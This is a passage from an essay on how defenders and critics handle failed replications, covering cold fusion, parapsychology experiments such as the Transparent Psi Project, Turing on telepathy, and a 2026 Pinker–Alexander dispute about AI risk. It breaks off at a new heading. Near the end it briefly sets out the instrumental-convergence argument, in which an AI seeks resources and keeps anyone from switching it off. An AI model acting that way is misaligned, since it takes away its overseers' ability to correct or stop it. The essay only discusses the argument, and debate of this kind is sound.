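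In the spring of 1989, a single failed replication was weak evidence against cold fusion. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher in the field, reports that Fleischmann and Pons claimed heat from only 10–20% of their electrodes, and that MIT's well-known failure had tested just one. If the true rate was 10%, one electrode would show no heat nine times out of ten even if the claim was true, so the likelihood ratio of that result was 0.9. But six of the thirteen groups that found no heat had run about 50 cells between them. If each cell had the same independent 10% chance of success, the probability that all 50 would fail is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 200. At 20%, it is about one in 70,000. Defenders could still explain the failures if all these laboratories had made the same mistake, and they proposed several such mistakes.

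### What defenders said had gone wrong

Some defenders blamed the failed replications on the palladium, and laboratories tested this by exchanging metal. Harwell and Chalk River, a Canadian nuclear laboratory, found no heat with palladium from Johnson Matthey, the firm that had also supplied the Utah group, while the groups that found heat had bought theirs from several suppliers. When these groups gave complete cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories usually could not confirm the heat. Defenders also suggested unknown impurities or an unknown condition of the metal's surface. This was an ad hoc rescue, because nobody could look for an unnamed impurity.

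The claim that laboratories had loaded too little deuterium into the metal was much better. At a conference in Hawaii in December 1993, American and Japanese groups reported that they almost always saw excess heat above a ratio of 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and never below it. A laboratory can measure this ratio without measuring heat, so the claim offered a way out of the regress and made a new prediction, as Lakatos required.

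The loading explanation was hard to test, because few laboratories could load palladium that far. Sandia National Laboratories told the Energy Research Advisory Board in June 1989 that it had reached loading ratios of 0.9 and 1.6 by other methods and detected no charged particles. But it was looking for fusion products in those samples and did not report on heat. By 2004, advocates were telling the Department of Energy that they could reproduce the heat at will under the proper conditions. Most reviewers, including people who believed in the heat, replied that the effect was not repeatable, according to the department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004). If poor loading had caused the failures, eleven years should have been enough to make the experiment dependable.

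Others said that the runs had been too short. But Bell Laboratories ran cells for up to 40 days and Chalk River for 47 without finding heat, whereas several groups had reported it within hours from electrodes of similar size. Others complained that critics had used too little current, but some critics had used far more than the lowest current at which other groups reported heat.

Defenders also questioned the competence and fairness of the critics. Some critics were hostile, and one speaker in Baltimore accused the Utah team of "incompetence and delusion". But a hostile scientist can still measure heat correctly, and people can test the defenders' accusation by having sympathetic scientists take the measurements or by taking them in the claimants' own laboratory. Michael Salamon and other Utah scientists monitored cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours and found no neutrons above the background,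 which meant that no cell was emitting more than about one a second. This counts against the claim only if some of those cells were producing heat at the time. The university later let four outside scientists review its work. They found some evidence of excess heat but no proof of fusion, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*.

One result also favours the defenders. In 1996 a team of engineers under Lonchampt set out to copy the original experiment exactly. They reported excess heat of up to 5% below 70°C and up to 150% at boiling point, and put their largest possible error at 1% of the input power. Michael McKubre, a leading researcher in the field, wrote in 2008 that he knew of no other exact replication. He was criticising his colleagues for not having made more in nineteen years.

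None of these excuses accounted for the missing neutrons. Some advocates proposed that the energy went straight into the metal as vibrations, and that the reaction produced helium-4, which normally happens about once in ten million fusions. If so, the helium should increase with the heat, which could be tested. The evidence that advocates submitted in 2004 included helium in five of sixteen cells that had reportedly produced heat, mostly in amounts very close to the background. Air contains helium, so a leak could have had the same effect. Other defenders stopped claiming fusion but still claimed an anomaly, as in Scientific American's *It's Not Cold Fusion... But It's Something*. That revision is honest if they announce it, but a claim that "something" is happening rules out much less than a claim of fusion.

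### Doubt as a disorder

In a 1953 lecture on "pathological science", the chemist Irving Langmuir described researchers who had convinced themselves of effects that did not exist. Critics later applied the term to cold fusion, which Cromer (1993), in *Pathological Science*, calls a textbook example. In his 2004 lecture *Pathological Disbelief*, the physicist and Nobel laureate Brian Josephson described an opposite disorder, in which scientists reject phenomena that are "almost certainly real" for reasons as bad as those of Langmuir's researchers. In his abstract for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he complained that "narrow-minded people" could use the scientific system to block advances.

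When the Department of Energy had just agreed to review the field again, Josephson also predicted that reviewers who simply looked at the research would almost inevitably conclude that fusion can take place at ordinary temperatures. Advocates chose the evidence and the speakers for the eighteen reviewers, nine of whom spent a day listening to six research groups. The reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Two thirds of those who commented on whether nuclear reactions occurred found the evidence inconclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced. Scientific American reported that Hagelstein, who had helped to write the submission, disputed the count, but even a somewhat more favorable count would be far from what Josephson expected.

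Anyone who accepts his diagnosis can call the reviewers' doubt another symptom, and then no review can count against cold fusion. In *Cold fusion*, a letter to *Nature*, Josephson (2012) did acknowledge errors in his own side's nuclear measurements of 1989. Messinger and colleagues come closer to making their account immune to criticism. They tell readers who scoff that they welcome such reactions as "living manifestations of the history" they describe. By conservation of expected evidence, if scoffing supports their account, a respectful reception would have to count against it.

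Critics of cold fusion also psychologize the people who study it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* objects to a *Wired* writer's comparison of researchers in the field to an "aggrieved mini-cult". Langmuir's label, "pathological science", is more defensible when critics use it to describe features of the data, such as effects that stay close to the limit of detection, and then show that the data have those features.

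### Whether critics closed the question too early

Messinger and colleagues argue that physicists dismissed cold fusion too quickly. Most of the early failures, they say, were not replications, because nobody had the full protocol, yet many physicists had made up their minds within six weeks. David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. When Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, submitted a paper proposing critical experiments, the reviewers complained that he had not proved his assumptions. He resigned from the American Physical Society over their contempt. Huw Price, one of Messinger's two co-authors, thinks scientists are also too quick to dismiss the complaint that cold fusion was treated unfairly. George Musser writes in *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026)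 that a journal had just rejected a paper by Price on the subject.

The history also argues that wrongly dismissing a source of clean energy would do so much harm that the panel should have asked for convincing evidence that the effect did not exist, instead of noting a lack of convincing evidence that it did. High stakes are a good reason to fund tests of an unlikely idea, but they do not make the idea more likely to be true. No number of null results could meet this demand while advocates can still attribute each one to unknown reasons.

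The critics' argument about the neutrons was sound. It did not depend on the missing protocol, because anyone who attributed the heat to deuterium fusion had to explain where the fusion products were. The failed replications were weak evidence in early May and much stronger by November, after longer runs and exchanges of material. They never showed that nothing interesting happens to deuterium in metals, and the panel did not claim this. Mockery did harm by discouraging people from running the experiments that might have settled the matter. In 2004 nearly all the reviewers, including sceptics, thought agencies should consider well-designed proposals, though none recommended a dedicated programme.

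### Google, ARPA-E and the experiments of 2025 and 2026

In 2015 Google began secretly funding a new investigation of cold fusion, which grew to about 12 projects and 30 researchers. Its organisers had looked for scientists who were open to the idea, so nobody could easily blame the outcome on hostility. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*, reported no evidence of the effect. The paper added that nobody had yet credibly achieved the conditions advocates thought necessary, so the result did not rule out cold fusion.

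Messinger and colleagues object that this was not a true replication either, because the original protocols had never been specified well enough. That was a fair reply in April 1989, but thirty years later it mostly counts against the cold fusion claim. Only the claim's advocates could have written down a procedure that works, and without one, no experiment can count as a failed replication.

ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, tried to end the stalemate by giving about $10 million to eight projects after a 2022 call for proposals. It wanted either a single experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat or a decisive negative answer. It asked for specific hypotheses and publication in leading journals, and gave priority to detecting neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles over measuring heat. Messinger and Metzler disclose that they work on one of the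 funded projects.

Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published again in *Nature* in 2025, this time with a positive result on a different question. *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, 2025) describes firing a beam of deuterium ions at palladium, where some fused with deuterium already in the metal. When the researchers switched on an electrochemical cell attached to the target to push in more deuterium, the fusion rate rose by 15%, with an uncertainty of two percentage points. The device produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. That corresponds to fewer than 2,000 fusions a second.

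Fleischmann and Pons claimed in 1989 that electrolysis alone caused fusion, and that the fusion released more energy than they put in. In the 2025 experiment, an accelerator caused the fusion, and electrolysis only supplied more fuel for the beam to hit. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, considers the team vindicated, but only in their modest expectation that hydrogen in palladium would be worth studying. Anyone who cites the 2025 experiment as support for the 1989 claim is making a motte-and-bailey argument, using evidence for a modest claim to defend a much stronger one.

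Results from 2026 make the metal look more important. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the University of California, Davis loaded palladium and titanium foils with deuterium and measured fusion at energies below 2.5 kiloelectronvolts. The rates were up to a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) times those of the bare reaction, according to Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (2026). This weakens the panel's 1989 statement that nothing known about deuterium in solids suggested such an enhancement. But 2.5 kiloelectronvolts is about 100,000 times the typical thermal energy of an atom at room temperature. In August Berkeley Lab also advertised a method in which alpha particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in deuterium-loaded metal at ambient temperature. The reaction emits protons and neutrons at the energies expected from deuterium fusion, particles that were missing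 in 1989.

Claims of large amounts of heat continue separately. The French physicist Jean-Paul Biberian, whom Ventura (2026) interviewed for *Cold Fusion & LENR*, reports ten watts of excess heat from ten grams of nickel-alloy powder in his home laboratory near Avignon. He plans a 100-watt experiment and then a reactor of several kilowatts. A larger reactor in the same house would still be a private demonstration. Another laboratory could test the existing claim with ten grams of the powder and Biberian's written instructions.

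## Parapsychology and the experiments sceptics were said to spoil

Parapsychologists study *psi*, their word for supposed abilities such as moving objects by thought and extrasensory perception (ESP), which includes telepathy and precognition (knowing future events). Like the defenders of cold fusion, they have had to explain why other laboratories often find nothing. Chemists who blame the palladium can send their critics better metal, but some parapsychologists blame the critics' minds, which the critics cannot leave out of the experiment.

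The British psychologists Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French met this explanation in 2011, after repeating an experiment by the American psychologist Daryl Bem. Bem claimed it showed that people remember words better if they practise them after the memory test. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) describes three attempts, with 150 participants in all, none of which found the effect. According to The NESS (2011), a sceptics' website, one journal referee found no fault with the method but advised against publication, suggesting that the three sceptics might have unconsciously influenced the results with their own psychic powers. If that objection were accepted, no null result from a sceptic could count against psi.

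### How parapsychologists explain null results

The idea that doubt interferes with psi began as a testable claim. In the 1940s the psychologist Gertrude Schmeidler divided her participants into "sheep", who accepted that ESP might occur in her experiment, and "goats", who did not, and reported that the sheep scored higher. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* (Schlitz and Delorme, 2021) cites pooled results from 49 studies that support this *sheep–goat effect*. The effect could explain why a mixed group scores at chance, but it also predicts that the group's believers score above chance and its doubters below, which anyone can check by asking participants what they believe before the test.

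*Psi-missing* means scoring so far below chance that luck seems an unlikely explanation. Parapsychologists take it as a sign that ESP is steering people away from the target. *The Capricious, Actively Evasive, Unsustainable Nature of Psi* (Kennedy, 2003) mentions a teenage boy who scored well in informal tests at Duke University, then significantly below chance when the researchers tightened the controls. But if high and low scores both count as psi, luck can produce a success in two ways instead of one. Some researchers also find secondary patterns in data whose main result is null. A researcher who looks for ten unrelated patterns, each with a 5% chance of appearing by luck, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

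The *experimenter effect* has an ordinary and a paranormal version. Psychologists have good evidence that an experimenter's expectations can affect how people behave, and a fixed script or a computer can reduce this influence. The journal referee had in mind the paranormal version, in which the experimenter's own psi changes the outcome even when the experimenter follows a script.

Parapsychologists also report a *decline effect*, in which promising results fade. Kennedy cites an evaluation of seven series of studies in which the effect shrank by 90% on average after someone had published a summary. Sceptics attribute the decline to better controls, which removed earlier errors. Kennedy replies that some effects faded even though the controls stayed the same, as in a project to find land mines by ESP. Selection alone could produce such declines, because researchers tend to pursue whatever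 starts with a lucky run. Russell Targ, for example, reported nine correct forecasts of silver prices in a row, then eight correct out of nine, then eight wrong out of nine. If each forecast had an even chance of being right, chance alone would produce at least 18 correct out of 27, his total, about once in 16 tries.

Kennedy concluded from this that psi works for a while and then actively evades study. He considered whether hostile sceptics might suppress it by psychic means, even from a distance. If they could, the best experiment would be a private one by a few gifted people, on condition that "no one else will ever learn of any positive outcomes". Kennedy doubted this explanation and preferred another, that some higher consciousness uses psi to maintain people's sense of mystery.

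Kennedy did look for ways to test such ideas. If publicity weakens psi, for instance, effects should last longer when researchers announce several studies at once than when they announce them one at a time. In a later letter, *Response to letter on capricious psi* (2004), he conceded that psi might at worst lie outside experimental science, and compared it to the weather. But meteorologists make forecasts that can turn out wrong. The hypothesis that a higher consciousness keeps psi mysterious predicts mainly that firm evidence will never arrive, and so does the view that psi does not exist. The likelihood ratio of another failure between these two views is therefore close to 1.

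### Wiseman's charge and the sceptics' version of the same fault

In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, Wiseman (2010) accused parapsychologists of counting successes and explaining away failures. He said they ignore null results from exploratory work, blame failed replications on conditions that do not favour psi, search unsuccessful datasets for successful subsets, and treat declining effects as a property of psi. As in the invoice example, someone who counts results this way can become confident of a false claim.

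Among the parapsychologists who responded, Carter (2010) turned Wiseman's accusation back on him in *How Richard Wiseman Nullifies Positive Results and What to Do about it*. Baptista and Derakhshani (2014), in *Beyond the Coin Toss*, compared how often psi experiments replicate with the record of mainstream fields. The comparison is a reasonable answer to someone who demands perfect replication, but it does not excuse counting only the successes. Wiseman's argument doesn't show that the explanations for null results are false. If psi exists, some conditions may well suit it better than others, but its defenders have to name those conditions before the next experiment.

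Some sceptics have protected their own view from evidence even more thoroughly. In 2018 *American Psychologist* published a review by the parapsychologist Etzel Cardeña that found the evidence favourable to psi. The psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied in *Searching for the Impossible* that the claims could not be true because they conflict with basic principles of physics. Precognition, for example, would require an effect to come before its cause. Reber and Alcock wrote that pigs cannot fly, so any data showing that they do must be flawed, and they applied the same reasoning to psi. Elsewhere they said that they had not examined the data because the data were irrelevant.

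Cardeña objected that scientists cannot dismiss evidence without examining it, and that physics does not clearly forbid psi. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had objected in Zetetic Scholar in 1987 that critics who say a claim has been disproved are making a claim of their own and must support it with evidence, while doubters who merely find it unproved have nothing to prove. Alcock had once taken a more open approach, writing in the introduction to an earlier essay on his reasons for doubt that he had read the latest research partly to see whether anything might nudge him from his scepticism.

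Reber and Alcock had good reason to give psi a very low prior probability, but they didn't need to call the data irrelevant. Suppose a sceptic gives psi one chance in a million and thinks that luck, error or fraud would produce a positive result in one study out of 20. Even if psi guaranteed a positive result, the likelihood ratio would be only 20, and the result would raise the probability of psi to about one in 50,000. If better controls reduced false positives to one in 5,000, the same result would raise it to about one in 200. This sceptic can remain very doubtful and still have a reason to want better experiments, while no result could change the mind of someone who starts at a probability of zero.

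### Rules for the ganzfeld and a test with two experimenters

By the 1980s a few sceptics and parapsychologists had begun to negotiate over methods. They disagreed about the *ganzfeld*, a procedure in which a receiver relaxes with halved table-tennis balls over the eyes and steady noise in headphones while a sender in another room concentrates on a picture. The receiver then tries to pick that picture out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time on average. Ray Hyman, a sceptical psychologist, and Charles Honorton, a parapsychologist, published rival analyses of the early studies in 1985.

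After arguing over the studies, Hyman and Honorton (1986) wrote *A Joint Communiqué* together. They agreed that the overall effect was too large to attribute to selective reporting or repeated analysis, but still disagreed about whether it was evidence for psi. They wrote that the verdict would depend on new experiments by a wider range of researchers under stricter standards, and made recommendations on randomisation, judging, statistics and documentation.

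Honorton's laboratory then automated the procedure and reported 11 new studies with about 32% hits. Hyman accepted that the studies met most of the agreed standards, but he pointed to odd patterns in the data and wanted to wait for results from other laboratories. The two men had already agreed that a wider range of researchers must find the effect, so he was not adding a new requirement.

In 1999 Julie Milton and Wiseman pooled 30 later studies and found no significant effect. Bem and two colleagues replied that some of these studies had departed from the standard procedure. They asked raters who did not know the results to score how closely each study followed it, and the studies that followed it more closely had done better. This was a better defence than most, because the raters could not favour successful studies, but Bem and his colleagues thought of it only after seeing the null result.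 A later count of 59 studies found a hit rate of about 30%, and Psi Encyclopedia's *Ganzfeld ESP* still presents the method as a success. The communiqué had set out how to run a good study, but it did not commit either man to accepting any particular result as decisive.

Wiseman worked more closely with Marilyn Schlitz, a parapsychologist who had often obtained positive results. They tested whether people can sense that a hidden person is staring at them. Each experimenter watched volunteers over closed-circuit television at randomly chosen times, while a device recorded the electrical activity of the volunteers' skin. Both used the same laboratory, equipment and pool of volunteers. Schlitz obtained a significant result (p = 0.05), while Wiseman's results did not differ significantly from chance, according to the Psi Encyclopedia article *Richard Wiseman*.

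Believers could see this as an experimenter effect. But chance alone produces a result like Schlitz's about once in 20 attempts, and the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may easily be due to chance too. In a third experiment, the two researchers tested whether the difference came from how each of them treated the volunteers or from some psychic ability of their own. They found no significant effect on any measure, so they had no effect to explain.

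Schlitz went on looking for the influence of belief. She and Delorme recruited 32 experimenters, each of whom tested 12 people, and added a word-sorting test meant to reveal unconscious attitudes to psi. Its scores were related to participants' stated beliefs, but in the opposite direction from that predicted, so it is hard to know what the test measured.

### The Transparent Psi Project

In 2011 Bem published nine experiments on precognition in a leading psychology journal. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random after the guess. When the picture was erotic, participants guessed correctly in 53.1% of 1,560 trials, about 48 more than expected by chance. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) pooled 90 experiments of the kinds Bem had used, from 33 laboratories, and reported strong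 overall support for precognition. Sceptics attributed the result to flexible analysis and unpublished unsuccessful studies.

Zoltan Kekecs, a psychologist in Budapest, set out to repeat the first experiment in a way that neither side could easily dismiss. His team invited 142 researchers who had contributed to the debate, and 29 qualified for a panel, 15 who favoured psi and 14 sceptics. The panel included Bem, Kennedy and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a prominent critic of Bem's statistics. Its members rated the plan's quality and its security against bias from 0 to 9. The organisers had decided beforehand that consensus required a median of at least 8 on both, without wide disagreement. The first version fell short, but the revised one passed with medians of 8 and 9.

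*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes the safeguards. The team preregistered the study, publishing the design, the analysis and what each outcome would mean before collecting data. The panel approved a written conclusion for every possible outcome. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session, and the software sent each batch of results straight to a public archive. The team could stop collecting data only at fixed points, the first after 37,836 erotic trials, and only if four statistical tests all favoured the same answer.

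Kekecs and his team could do nothing about any psychic interference by experimenters. The project's supplement, *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023), points out that anyone who tried to measure such interference might influence the measurement. The team recorded how strongly each experimenter believed in psi and otherwise guarded against ordinary bias.

Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of the erotic trials. All four tests favoured chance, so the study ended at the first stopping point. In the team's simulations, such a study supports chance 96% of the time if there is no effect, but only about once in a thousand times if people are right 51% of the time. The likelihood ratio for an effect of that size, relative to no effect, is therefore about one thousandth. If people are right only 50.2% of the time, the study would still support chance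 in 70% of cases. That gives a ratio of 0.73, so the result is very weak evidence against an effect that small.

The sheep–goat effect could not explain away the result. If some people consistently score high and others low, each person's scores on odd- and even-numbered trials should be similar. The correlation between the two was 0.026, too close to zero to suggest such groups. The experimenters' beliefs made no detectable difference either, but most of the laboratory leaders were sceptics, which limits the comparison.

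In 2020, while the laboratories were still collecting data, Kekecs joined another group that ran the experiment online. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 26,483 participants in total. The first also failed to find Bem's effect, but participants scored slightly below chance. This looked like psi-missing, and the researchers could have published it as a discovery. Instead, they preregistered a second study to check it, which confirmed the low score (p = 0.013). They then ran a third, larger study, in which the effect disappeared.

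| Experiment | Erotic trials | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem (2011) | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, first study | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, second study | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, third study | 217,800 | 50.07% |

Across the second and third studies, people were right about 49.92% of the time, well within the range expected by chance. Walleczek's group admits that believers could still call the second result a psychic effect that did not last, but considers a false positive more plausible.

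### What the two camps accepted afterwards

Before anyone saw the data, both camps agreed that results matching chance would mean Bem's procedure was unlikely to yield evidence for ESP, even if ESP exists. This conclusion left open that psi might be very rare, very weak or dependent on some unknown condition. Such results would count against one experiment but not against the existence of psi, so a believer could accept them and still believe in psi.

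Patrizio Tressoldi, a parapsychologist who had sat on the panel and run one of the laboratories, later objected that the project had used ordinary volunteers in a normal state of mind. Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* reports that he thinks selected people in special states of consciousness offer a better chance of finding psi. Researchers can test this, so it is a legitimate proposal for the next experiment. But Bem had also used ordinary volunteers, so Tressoldi's objection cannot explain why Bem's result failed to replicate.

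Dean Radin, another parapsychologist, objected to safeguards such as strict preregistration and detailed recording. He argued that they assume that observing something does not change it, which he thinks is wrong for psi. Testing his objection would require running the experiment with looser records, but a positive result could then come from either psi or the looser records. Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, raises the broader question of whether the scientific method suits psi at all. If it doesn't, neither the successful experiments nor the failed ones are evidence about psi.

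One sceptic, the statistician Andrew Gelman, had refused to take part. He told Kekecs that preregistration would not solve the problem of small effects and poor measurements, and that the study had a 5% chance of getting a significant result by luck, which would cause more confusion. His worry about measurement was reasonable, but Kekecs's design reduced the chance of a positive result by luck to less than one in 5,000.

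Kennedy, who had once proposed that psi evades study, became one of the strictest inspectors of psi experiments. He audited the project after its publication and found several lapses, which Kekecs and colleagues listed in a correction in August 2023. For example, the outside record of software changes had not worked as planned, and one auditor had ties to a participating laboratory. Kekecs's team agreed with Kennedy that the lapses were unlikely to matter for a null result, but wrote that some would have cast doubt on a positive one. The low prior probability of psi partly justifies this difference, since a surprising result is more likely to come from hidden error. But someone with access to the software could have removed hits as easily as added them, so a believer could fairly raise the same doubt about the null result.

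The dispute changed methods more than beliefs. In 2012 Kennedy and the psychologist Caroline Watt founded a registry where parapsychologists can record their study plans in advance. According to Psi Encyclopedia, Kennedy now distrusts most of the older experiments but remains convinced by his own experiences that psi occurs. Outside parapsychology, *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, a 2025 review, counts Bem's paper among the events that led psychologists to reform their methods. The failed replication received less publicity than Bem's findings, which he had discussed on American television. The Skeptic complained in *The Transparent Psi Project* that the replication had made no headlines.

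### Turing's telepathic witness and the chatbot as a psychic

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, Alan Turing wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and he considered ESP a strong objection to his test. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the person is telepathic and the interrogator asks both players to name the suits of 400 hidden cards, the person might get 130 right, while the machine can only guess and gets perhaps 104. The interrogator can then tell them apart by their scores.

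Turing then saw that the interrogator might have psychic powers too. If the machine guessed with a random number generator, the interrogator might unconsciously influence the generator and improve the machine's score. "With ESP anything may happen", he wrote. He proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". He did not explain how to build such a room or check that it worked, and Kekecs's team met the same difficulty seventy years later.

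In *The LLMentalist Effect* (2023), the writer Baldur Bjarnason compared chatbots to fake psychics, arguing that they seem intelligent for the same reason that *cold reading* works. A cold reader makes statements that would fit almost anyone, and the client supplies the details and later remembers the reading as remarkably accurate. Chatbots run on language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Bjarnason thought that their answers also seem specific but are generic, and that their intelligence is an illusion in the user's mind.

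If he is right, the apparent ability should vanish when nobody is there to read meaning into the answer. A computer can test a program or check every step of a formal proof, and vague flattery will pass neither check. Language models now regularly write programs and proofs that pass. This refutes cold reading as a general explanation of what they can do, though it does not settle whether they think.

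The comparison is stronger when the user is the only judge, as in conversations about personality or feelings. *A psychic's con*, a hostile reply to Bjarnason on Freethought Blogs, cites a chatbot's harsh description of the blogger as evidence against the theory because he found it true, but clients of cold readers also say their readings are true. The post's better evidence is the chatbot's detailed advice on polishing a Japanese blade, part of which a human expert confirmed. Even in that exchange, when the blogger reported that the pattern in the steel had suddenly appeared, the chatbot answered that this was supposed to happen around then, though it had not predicted when the pattern would appear.

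A ganzfeld-style test could distinguish a chatbot's insight into its users from cold reading. The chatbot would write descriptions of four users from their past conversations, leaving out names and other identifying facts, and each user would try to pick out their own. If the descriptions would fit anyone, users should be right about 25% of the time.

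## The Pinker–Alexander dispute: explaining opinions by psychology and motive

In his 1950 paper, Turing also discussed an objection to thinking machines that he called "heads in the sand". The objection is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". Turing thought few people put it so openly but most felt it. He expected intellectuals to feel it strongly, because they value thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the argument was substantial enough to need refuting, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps to be sought in the transmigration of souls.

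The objection gives a reason to wish that machines could not think, but no reason to believe it, so Turing had nothing to refute. He suspected that the same feeling explained the popularity of the theological objection, which holds that thinking belongs to the immortal soul. But he answered that objection on its own terms before speculating about its appeal.

People who diagnose their opponents today often don't answer their arguments. The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg, for example, writes of "AI denialism". He thinks that people who call AI a bubble and its output slop are in the first stage of grief over the prospect of losing their place as the most intelligent beings. Some of them may be, but they could still be right, since whether AI is a bubble depends on what companies earn and what investors have paid for them, and whether its output is slop depends on the output itself. The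 diagnosis is also hard to rebut, because rejecting it looks like further denial, as with Josephson's "pathological disbelief".

### The challenge and the open letter

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned on X that AI might soon cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), also wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Many people ridiculed the warnings. On 20 September, Scott Alexander, whose essay on the motte-and-bailey appeared above, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, telling him he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous".

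In a second post that day, Alexander complained that Pinker had mostly attacked people. He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later. He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and denied ever calling him names such as "paranoid". He wrote that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person, and he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

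That is a good rule, but Pinker's denial does not fully answer the complaint. Alexander had objected to remarks about a group, some of which Pinker had passed on from other people. Pinker could have made or repeated such remarks without ever insulting Alexander by name.

An earlier statement by Pinker mixes the two kinds of criticism in one paragraph. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as writing that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationality and effective altruism movements, whose members try to reason well and to do as much good as they can. The remark about membership gives no reason to doubt their views, but the criticism of their habit does, because Pinker explained what they do wrong. He said that they start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning,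 adding one dubious assumption after another.

Anyone can check that criticism. Suppose a forecast of extinction needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The probability of the whole chain is then 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. If each step instead has a 50% chance, the probability is about 3%. So a long chain alone does not make the conclusion preposterous. Pinker has to show which steps are weak and how weak they are, and a defender can answer by supporting those steps or describing another way to reach the same outcome.

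One of Pinker's better-known criticisms does address a specific step in the argument that AI is dangerous. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes his remark about people "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". On this view, nothing would make a machine want power, because machines did not evolve to compete for rank as apes did. The commenter objected that Pinker had overlooked *instrumental convergence*, the argument that a system with almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. If that is right, a machine could seek power without any lust for it. The two sides can settle this disagreement without mentioning anyone's sex or way of life.

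### Alexander's answer

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that staged debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said that finding it had not been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and had wanted to read it back to him on a stage and watch him squirm. He promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and attack his honour afterwards, and he told readers which part was which.

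Pinker's first argument was that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needed no such theory. He argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people.

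Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had an exchange about GPT-3, which could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander had expected larger models to overcome such failures, and says that Pinker guessed they would not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was on Alexander's side, confirms in his account of the exchange that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

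Alexander's list of Pinker's failed predictions bears on the argument, though it can look like a personal attack. Pinker had offered the AI systems' blunders as signs of what such systems lack. If his account of intelligence led him to expect the blunders to persist, their disappearance is evidence against that account. Alexander's further remark that Pinker is "just being stubborn" adds nothing to this, because stubbornness would not make Pinker's reasons any better or worse.

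The record does not dispose of the whole argument, though. Mathematicians need no laboratory, so a proof about fluid flow tells us little about how far an AI system could get in a field where it has to wait for experiments. Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, and says that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular point. That is a fair reply to someone who expects it just below human ability. But it does not support his confident "will" either, since not knowing where a curve flattens is no guarantee that it passes a given mark. (In parts of mathematics it already has.)

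Alexander also answered the claim that intelligence is not one thing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have reported similar patterns in rats and primates, and Alexander sees one in AI, because the models that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. This makes it reasonable to call one model more intelligent than another, though a system can still be brilliant at one task and poor at the next.

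In his first argument, Pinker had attacked "perfect omniscience", and Alexander defended only the claim that models will become more intelligent than people. That claim is easier to defend, but extinction would also require such a system to have goals that conflict with ours and the means to pursue them.

### Pinker's long essay

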